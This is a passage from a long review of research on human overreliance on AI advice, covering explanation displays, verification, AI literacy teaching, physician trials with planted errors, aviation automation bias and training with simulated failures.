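| Claims: with reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |
| Cars: overall advice only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 |
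| Cars: with separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 0.38 |

The d' values are rough because they come from group averages. For the praise task, the share of right verdicts that people accepted follows from two figures that Chen and colleagues do report, accuracy and overreliance:

accuracy = 0.8 × share of right verdicts accepted + 0.2 × share of wrong verdicts rejected

Within each task, d' hardly changes from one display to another, but how often people accept the AI's advice does. In the car experiment, the fullest display increased acceptance of right advice by about 10 percentage points and of wrong advice by about 8. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the AI every time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the groups differed almost exactly as they would have if people had simply agreed with the AI more often.

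Considered alone, explanations did slightly better in this experiment. They increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while acceptance of wrong advice rose only from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could easily be chance. This would be a small gain in d', a measure of how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, from 0.27 to 0.35. But a direct test found no sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

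When the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the technical details agreed, showing them increased acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was correct. Participants seem to have taken it as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. In a real system, disagreement might predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback, which these participants did not.

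### Tutors who were more sceptical but no better at spotting errors

In the praise experiment, the written rationale significantly increased overreliance, but highlighted phrases did not. Neither significantly affected accuracy. Both slowed people down, from six or seven seconds per message with only a verdict to between 10 and 13 seconds.

The messages the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who misjudged them about 53% of the time without any AI. Seeing the wrong verdict by itself raised that figure to 71%.

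Trained tutors were more sceptical than the online workers of both right and wrong verdicts. When both groups saw only the verdict, tutors accepted 66% of the wrong ones and 79% of the right ones, compared with about 76% and 87% for the online workers. The two groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones (d' was about 0.4 for both), but tutors were less accurate overall, with 71% correct against 75%. Tutors may have had no relevant advantage on this task, since all participants had just had a lesson on effective praise and the two groups were about equally accurate without AI.

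### Reading the evidence instead of the explanation

People checking claims had the highest d' of the three groups. They could also open two documents the AI had used, next to its verdict. Nearly two thirds of the 208 participants opened both for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using these documents more often than the explanations, the certainty score or their own knowledge.

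People partly substituted written explanations for the evidence. Just over half of those who had an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who had none. This did no measurable harm here, but it might in a workplace where an explanation sounds convincing and the evidence takes an hour to read.

Warren and colleagues gave the documents to every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether the documents caused the high d'. The claims may also have been easier to judge than used cars, and each person saw only eight claims. Choosing to do more research isn't quite the same as rejecting a verdict, since someone might choose it even when she thinks the verdict is probably right.

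Other research makes the documents' effect plausible but doesn't establish it. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But people opened a source only 22 to 28% of the time, so the presence of respectable links may have mattered more than their content. In the fact-checking experiment, the documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. Participants also used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had picked the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness.

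### Nurses and neurosurgeons

Clinicians might make better use of explanations because they know more about the task. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants looked at ten patients' vital signs and lab results and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each patient would need urgent care. In some conditions they also saw an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, annotations marking relevant data, or both.

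Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, but when the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. A share of correct answers can't fall by more than 100%, so performance was presumably measured as something like the difference in concern between real emergencies and other patients, which is negative when people worry more about the other patients.

The annotations made little difference, even when the data they marked didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the solid red bar that displayed the prediction "roundly overwhelmed" their effect. Participants could see the patient's data the whole time, so they had evidence against a wrong prediction. Nearly all of them were students, and experienced nurses might have resisted wrong predictions more, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

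Experienced specialists didn't gain much from a heat map either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The prediction helped, but the further gain with the heat map, about seven readings out of 875, wasn't statistically significant and could be due to practice, since the map always came last. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the surgeons became better at rejecting wrong predictions. If wrong predictions were rare, a real improvement would barely affect the total.

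A biased model can make clinicians less accurate. *An Exploratory Study*, which tests language models on urological images, mentions an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI was deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. To protect patients from such a model, an explanation would need a much larger effect than the nurses' annotations or the surgeons' heat maps had.

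People may value explanations that don't help them catch errors. The same review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts, in which counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But someone can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong output. In the first apartment experiment, people with the two-feature formula said they had more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely.

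### The average result

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that explanations gave no further improvement over predictions alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

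The second finding is consistent with AI improving people's accuracy. A doctor who is right 70% of the time might reach 78% with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Her accuracy has risen by eight percentage points, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. The finding is mainly evidence against the idea that a human check will catch the AI's errors while keeping its right answers.

An average effect close to zero can also mean that some explanations help people catch errors while others encourage people to accept them. It therefore matters what the helpful ones have in common.

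### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people overrely on AI partly because checking its answers isn't worth the effort. People can accept the AI's answer at once, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, mostly without being aware of it.

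Here is a simple version of the calculation. Let p be how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, B the benefit of a right answer, and C the cost of checking. If checking always turns a wrong answer into a right one, she should check when

p × B > C

Suppose an operator earns 50 cents for a right answer and expects the AI to be wrong one time in five. Checking the AI's answer is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the reward is one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent, and she might reasonably accept whatever the AI gives her. An explanation helps only if it reduces the effort of checking, so it doesn't help if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

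Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Online workers had to find the real exit among four, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised first and got feedback, so they had seen the AI make a mistake.

The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route had no detectable effect on overreliance in the 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, but reduced it in the 50 by 50 mazes. Accuracy also increased on the largest mazes, so people probably weren't just rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong.

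The next experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". These give the same route, but a reader has to trace it through the maze one step at a time. People overrelied more with the directions than with the line, and about as much as with no explanation.

The researchers also tried making errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version and each saw just three wrong answers. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance was lower when the bonus for a right answer was 50 cents than when it was one cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) recounts that workers could also give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued that help more on harder mazes, and valued a simple explanation more than a complicated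 one.

These results suggest that whether people accept a machine's answers depends on the circumstances. Participants checked more when checking was easy or when a right answer paid well, even without an interface that forced them to think before answering.

The mazes, however, were unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers had given every wrong answer a visible illegal step, whereas a heat map for a false alarm can look sensible. Vasconcelos herself told Stanford HAI that few existing methods produce explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and suggested that developers might need to build some.

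The same calculation helps explain why people rarely check a very reliable aid. If the aid is wrong once in 200 cases, p is only 0.005. In a hospital, catching an error can be enormously beneficial, but mostly to the patient, while the tired clinician has to make the effort of every check. A display that makes checking easier and a schedule that leaves time for it would both help her.

### Whether the explanation can settle the matter

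In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) ask whether an explanation lets a person determine if the answer is right, which they call verification. A route drawn through a maze allows verification because anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Checking the route only requires tracing it, though finding it may take a long search. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are easier to check than to find, including some that no known method solves quickly.

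If a person can check every answer perfectly, even a bad AI is useful. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right and h the share the person gets right alone. She accepts the AI's right answers and solves the rest herself, so the pair's accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × h

Fok and Weld describe an AI that is right only 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. An AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time score 92% together. The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others. This assumption is often too optimistic, as the messages in the praise experiment showed, but the potential gain is still far larger than any gain in the experiments on heat maps and written rationales.

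Most explanations, such as lists of features and weights, don't allow this kind of checking. Mishra and colleagues similarly attribute their result to explanations that described the AI's assessment but gave people no new evidence about the car.

Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. An unfaithful explanation can still help if the reader can check it, as a pharmacist can by redoing a drug calculation. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to debug a model or predict where it will fail, which may include an operator who uses the same model for years.

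To support their argument, they classify earlier research into 29 study-task pairings. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. The combination also did better in the other three, but it was unclear whether explanations helped, since predictions and confidence scores had the same effect without them.

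The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results had come out. The judgement isn't always obvious. For example, they say a written rationale for questions about a long document doesn't allow verification, but an interactive one for questions about long texts does. A stronger test would have other people rate the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

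### Mazes and film reviews

The two accounts can be compared on a maze, where the AI's answer is easy to check, and on a film review, which is harder to check. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI classifies a review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Those phrases praise the special effects and the theme, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

The highlighted phrases are praise, and they may be exactly what the model relied on to label the review positive. But to check that label, a person has to read the rest of the review, which means doing the task herself. If she reads only the highlights, she will probably accept the wrong label. Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of highlighting on sentiment, and according to Fok and Weld, it was no more helpful than the AI's confidence score.

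Both accounts predict this failure, but for different reasons. On the cost-benefit account, a short review is already easy to read, so the highlights save hardly any effort. On the verification account, the highlights would fail even for a very long review, because readers can't tell from the highlighted phrases whether the verdict is right.

People could use the written directions for the maze to check the answer, but following them took too much effort, and the directions didn't reduce overreliance. A heat map on a brain scan takes only a moment to look at, but it doesn't establish the diagnosis, and it gave the neurosurgeons no significant further improvement. One experiment of each kind is thin evidence, but together they suggest that an explanation has to let people verify the answer with less effort than doing the task themselves.

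An explanation's content matters more than its format. Suppose someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The highlighting is the same kind as in the film review, but here one sentence is enough to check the answer. This works only if the source deserves trust, and people can easily misjudge that, as did the fact-checkers who were impressed by unsourced statistics.

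For some predictions, no display can show whether they are correct at the time of the decision. If two loan applicants with identical records get the same prediction and only one repays, nothing in the records shows which prediction was wrong. The same applies to reoffending risk scores, and partly to a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis tonight.

In such cases, Fok and Weld think researchers should judge reliance by the person's strategy. She can reasonably accept the model's answer if she can expect the model to do better than she would, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Their example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Under the usual definition, accepting one of the AI's rare errors counts as overreliance, even though accepting its answer was the only sensible choice. For predictions of this kind, the share of wrong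 outputs that people accept partly measures bad luck, and the model's track record is more useful to the operator than an explanation of each score.

Even in a maze, a route can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none, because one route that crosses a wall doesn't rule out others. Similarly, if a CT tool flags a bleed and marks the spot, the clinician may be able to confirm or reject the flag within seconds. If the tool reports no bleed, it has no spot to mark, and the clinician must read the whole scan to confirm that.

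## Does teaching people about AI reduce overreliance?

When no display can show whether an output is right, another option is to teach operators about AI. The simplest way is a warning, such as a line under a chatbot's answer reminding users that it makes mistakes. AI literacy instruction goes further, explaining in general terms how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. Neither usually covers the weaknesses of a particular model, so operators have to judge each output using general knowledge.

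Few experiments compare people who were taught about AI with people who weren't and also record how both groups respond to correct and incorrect outputs. Researchers need both the comparison and the record to tell whether teaching helps. Two prominent trials with physicians had no untrained group.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. The other half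 got recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when the recommendations had no errors and 76.1% when they did.

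These averages mix cases with right and wrong advice. If the physicians who received errors did as well as their colleagues on the three sound recommendations, they scored about 62% on the three flawed ones, because 73.3 is halfway between 84.9 and 61.7. The same calculation for the first-choice diagnosis also gives about 62%. So the errors may have lowered scores by more than 20 points in the cases where they occurred, though the physicians probably still got most of those diagnoses right. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

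Twenty hours of teaching didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or, say, 30.

The 14-point difference also combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations. A physician who recognised all three errors and worked out those cases without ChatGPT would probably still have scored lower than a colleague who had read the right answers. Separating the two effects would take a third group that received no recommendations.

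Another objection, from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, is that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter may also diagnose the wrong disease. To show automation bias in particular, the study would have needed a group of physicians who received the same errors under a colleague's name. If those physicians did equally badly, the problem would be misleading advice in general.

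Even if the objection is right, the result is just as worrying for patients, because a wrong diagnosis harms them whatever its source. But the objection affects what a course should contain. If physicians defer to software in particular, teaching them how language models go wrong might help. If they defer to any plausible suggestion, teaching them to commit to a diagnosis before they read anyone else's might be better.

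### What the companion trial adds

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had a much more encouraging result. In this trial, 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan took AI training that specifically covered language models. The researchers then randomly gave some of them access to a language model plus conventional resources, and the others conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, and both groups took about ten minutes per case.

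The trial measured how access to a model affected trained physicians. Again, there was no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much from access. The result is therefore not evidence of a critical need for AI education, although the trial's abstract presents it that way.

The model alone did even better, scoring 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected or overlooked good advice, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because answers earned credit for supporting evidence, opposing evidence and next steps. A language model will list all of these at length, while a physician with a time limit may write down only what seems important.

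The score of 42.6% without a model is well below the roughly 62% that physicians seem to have scored on the flawed cases in the trial with planted errors. The two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the flawed recommendations made physicians score lower than they would have with no recommendations.

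Medical students also seem to struggle to judge how AI affects their reasoning. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. Every student heard the lecture, so this experiment can't show the lecture's effect either.

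### Four minutes of AI literacy

A much smaller experiment, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), did include an untaught group. It randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text, illustrated its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and advised on prompts and sensible use. The control text only introduced ChatGPT in general terms. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the control.

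They then worked on eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers on the screen, four of them right and four wrong. In one puzzle, four girls are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old. Siiri's age plus Emma's is divisible by five, and so is Siiri's plus Rita's. What do Siiri's and Ivi's ages add up to? Siiri must be 12, which makes Ivi 14 and the answer 26. A student can check this in a minute or two, but 21 of the 36 accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

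Puppart and Aru report the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted or rejected. From these we can calculate d', which measures how well a group told right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is lower when a group accepted answers more readily.

| | Control text (17 students) | AI literacy text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) |
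| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Overreliance was seven points lower among the taught students, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance almost half the time. The rise in underreliance was statistically significant. The taught students were more suspicious of ChatGPT and, if anything, worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

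The sample is far too small to establish that the text reduced discrimination. Even if we treat all 288 decisions as independent, which they aren't because each student made eight of them, a 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from a loss of about 1.0 to a gain of about 0.25. Puppart and Aru also removed five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds but kept students who skimmed the control text, so the comparison is no longer purely randomized.

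The data don't rule out the possibility that the lesson made students averse to ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt that it did, because aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But if the taught students had kept the control group's d' of 0.73 and only adopted a stricter threshold (the c of −0.15 in the table), they would have accepted about 70% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Their actual figures differ from these by only five or six decisions each, which could easily be chance.

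The procedure may also have exaggerated underreliance. Students had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and those who said no could then choose only from four other answers. A student who had just read that she should verify ChatGPT's claims might have said no so she could work out the puzzle herself. If she reached the same answer as ChatGPT, she could no longer choose it. In a real task, she could have checked ChatGPT's answer and then accepted it.

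Rejecting wrong answers didn't help much either. Across both groups, students rejected 69 of ChatGPT's wrong answers but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases, or 32%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Overall, students got 43% of the puzzles right, less than the 50% they would have got by copying ChatGPT every time. The missing option explains part of that gap, but the low success rate after rejecting wrong answers shows that a lesson about AI can persuade students to doubt an answer without giving them the mathematics to find a better one.

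The students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about those. They also took no longer to decide than the control group.

Across both groups, students who took longer accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Puppart and Aru see this as support for the idea that overreliance comes from fast thinking. But slower students also rejected more right answers. Students who spend longer on a puzzle may be more inclined to reject any suggestion from ChatGPT, so these correlations don't show that slow thinking helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

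### Better results from other lessons

Other short interventions have done better, according to Puppart and Aru's review of earlier work. Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute AI literacy text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Bo and colleagues reported the same in 2024 for reminders to verify a language model's answers. If both kinds of error fall, people have become better at judging when to trust AI, not just more suspicious of it.

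In a 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin told participants that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and overreliance fell significantly. This warning gives people a reason to distrust some outputs more than others, provided they can recognise unfamiliar data. A radiographer, for example, could check scans from a new machine more carefully. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives her no basis for choosing which scans to check. The drop in overreliance alone doesn't establish that the participants distrusted some outputs more than others.

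Surveys of existing knowledge are harder to interpret. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues that Puppart and Aru cite, clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Familiarity was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in age, specialty or confidence.

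A longer lesson might achieve more than a page of text. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The pupils also practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, evaluating the reply and revising the prompt if necessary.

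Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually one running GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important information and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete reply, but the pupils didn't know that. A control group that hadn't attended the workshop solved the same problems.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
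|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

This looks better than the Estonian result, since the taught pupils rejected many more poor prompts and only slightly more good ones. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d' for each pupil. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. More importantly, this d' measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, and someone who can write a good prompt may still accept a wrong answer to it.

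Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's replies were correct. The workshop group's judgements depended more on whether the prompt was good or poor, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate evaluation. Evaluating replies is closer to what an operator needs to do. But the pupils may have distrusted replies because they noticed the prompt was poor, which wouldn't help them spot a wrong reply to a good prompt.

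The workshop seems to have helped pupils act usefully on their doubts. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about four points lower than when they accepted one. There was no such drop in the workshop group. Similarly, an operator's doubt about an output helps only if she has a reasonable way to resolve it.

These results warrant caution. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one class may already have been better at science or had a better teacher. Their analysis accounted for repeated answers by the same pupil but not for differences between classes, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. They also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The final scores were only about one point apart, and two days is too short to know whether the effect lasts.

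Pupils' questionnaire ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they scored. A hospital that evaluates an AI course by asking staff whether they feel better prepared may therefore learn very little about how they will handle wrong outputs.

### Telling people to be suspicious

An employer can tell people to distrust AI instead of explaining how it works. Peters and Scharlau tested this approach in their 2025 paper *Interacting with fallible AI*, which is described in a news summary from TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University. Participants classified geometric shapes in one task and judged whether images were real or AI-generated in another. An AI gave them advice, and the researchers deliberately reduced the quality of that advice during the experiment. They also told some participants to question every piece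 of advice.

The instruction to be sceptical didn't improve performance and tended to make it slightly worse. According to Peters, it hardly affected how people used the AI's advice. Participants trusted the AI less when they noticed it making more errors, so the errors influenced them more than the instruction did. Their trust didn't fully recover when the AI improved again. Hospital staff could similarly keep ignoring a model after a run of bad outputs, even once the vendor has fixed it.

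Warning people that an AI system can make errors can lead them to check more, at least in some settings. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to choose suitable job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about possible errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not.

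Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation may arise because diligent people do both, regardless of what they are told. Participants who had learned about errors also rated their own decisions more highly, but the French pupils' questionnaires show why such ratings need independent confirmation.

The effort of checking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues studied with mazes, may explain why warnings have such different effects. A warning can raise an operator's estimate of how likely an error is, but it doesn't make checking any easier. If the evidence is one click away on a dashboard, a modest rise in that estimate may be enough to make her check. If she has to solve a mathematical puzzle or read a whole scan, she may accept the output anyway or reject it without checking.

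### What happened when researchers told crews about automation bias?

The oldest evidence comes from aviation, and later reviews disagree about it. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey claimed that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But Kupfer and colleagues report that participants in a flight simulation did better after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. The original experiments explain much of the disagreement.

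Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people who worked alone. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment and identifies the participants, who weren't pilots, as 144 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a computer screen while they watched four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when they had to respond to something.

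Six times, the aid announced something that the gauges or map contradicted, so following it was a commission error. Another six times, it didn't announce an event, so missing the event was an omission error. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Each student received one of three instructions before practising.

| What the students learned | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
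|---|---|
| They can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to overrely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who had learned about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than those with the basic instruction. They still followed the aid 43% of the time when it was wrong, even though they had infallible evidence on the same screen. Learning about automation bias had no detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages reduced either kind of error.

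The effect on commission errors may be weaker than the report suggests. Skitka gives an F value (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 12.80. If the 96 crews and solo participants were split evenly among the three instructions, the reported averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8. The overall difference among the instructions would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could well be due to chance. So the experiment provides stronger evidence that the full instruction beat the basic one than that telling people about automation bias helps more than just telling them they must check.

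It also can't show whether the students got better at telling the aid's correct announcements from its wrong ones, because we would need to know how often each group followed the aid when it was right. They plausibly did, since the gauges were always accurate and a student who checked them would have known which announcements to ignore, but most operators don't have a perfect gauge to check a model's output against.

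An announcement can remind people to check, which may be why commission errors fell and omission errors didn't. A student who has just learned about commission errors sees a message and remembers to look at the gauge. When no message appears, she must keep watching the gauges without a reminder while she works the joystick. In another experiment in the NASA report, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of them. Students could notice these events without an aid, so having one seems to have stopped them from looking.

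Another experiment supports the idea that commission errors came from a failure to check. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a plane with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, students didn't favour the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. This was a paper exercise, though, and pilots in an emergency rarely have a reliability figure for each instrument.

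Neither explicit training about automation bias nor prompts to verify automated information had a detectable effect on professional aircrews in *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001), and the crews still showed automation bias. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how it did on a separate control leg of the flight and how important the event was.

The two results can both be right. The students were learning an unfamiliar task and may not have known that people follow faulty aids, while the professional crews had years of habits that a short briefing might not change. The crews may also have known the danger already, or they may have improved slightly and the experiment was too small to detect it. Whatever the reason, the crews are the better guide to how experienced operators would respond.

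### Is it true that training cannot prevent automation bias?

If "prevent" means eliminate, Parasuraman and Manzey's claim fits these experiments well. Skitka's best-instructed students still made commission errors in more than 40% of cases, and Mosier's crews showed no improvement. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when the recommendations they received contained errors, although that trial can't establish how much of the decline was due to automation bias.

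The claim that instruction never reduces these errors is too strong. Skitka's trained students made fewer commission errors, and Morrill and Noetel's short text reduced both overreliance and underreliance in a different kind of task. But Kupfer and colleagues overstate the benefit when they describe Skitka's trained students as performing better without mentioning that their omission errors didn't fall. A clinician who learns to question a CT tool's flags may still assume a scan is clear when the tool flags nothing.

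We also can't conclude much about all training from a lesson that describes a bias. Pilots don't learn to handle an engine failure only by hearing that engines can fail. The aviation experiments tested whether knowing about automation bias changes how people behave. Repeatedly finding and correcting a system's actual errors would teach them something different.

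## Does practice with a model's failures work better than instruction?

In failure-exposure training, people practise with a system that makes actual errors and get feedback on whether they caught them. This is more than simple practice, which doesn't overcome complacency, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

The best evidence on exposure to failures comes from experiments by a group in Berlin. All participants were told that the system could fail, but only some experienced failures beforehand, so the results show what experiencing a failure adds to a warning.

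### A diagnostic aid on a simulated spacecraft

The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. The system kept the oxygen, pressure, temperature and carbon dioxide in a spacecraft cabin within a target range, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had to record a value every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, which left less time for checking.

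The students were well placed to check the aid's diagnoses. They had practised diagnosing faults by hand before using the aid, and they could use the readings to determine whether a diagnosis was right. If they ordered the wrong repair, the fault persisted, so they could discover the mistake about a minute later.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports results from 23 students. The researchers told all of them that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice. To make sure these students noticed, the experimenter had them write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. For the others, the aid worked perfectly during practice.

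In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The groups were tiny, since these percentages correspond to about eight people out of 10 and two out of 11, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

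The aid also gave no alarm for the 13th fault. This time 22.2% of the students who had only received the warning missed it, compared with 18.2% of the trained students, the same share as before. The untrained students had caught up, presumably because they had just experienced a missed alarm themselves. Practice had taught the trained students the same lesson before the test, whereas hospital staff without such practice would learn it from a failure involving a patient.

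The aid misdiagnosed the 14th and last fault, and 74% of all participants ordered the wrong repair. The two groups did about equally badly, but by then everyone had experienced two missed alarms in the test, so this comparison is weak evidence about the training. The first nine faults provide cleaner evidence. While the aid was silent, the trained students looked at 19 readings a minute and the others at 14, a barely statistically significant difference. But when the aid displayed a diagnosis, both groups checked about 60% of the relevant readings. Practice with missed alarms made students watch the system more closely but did not make them more careful about diagnoses.

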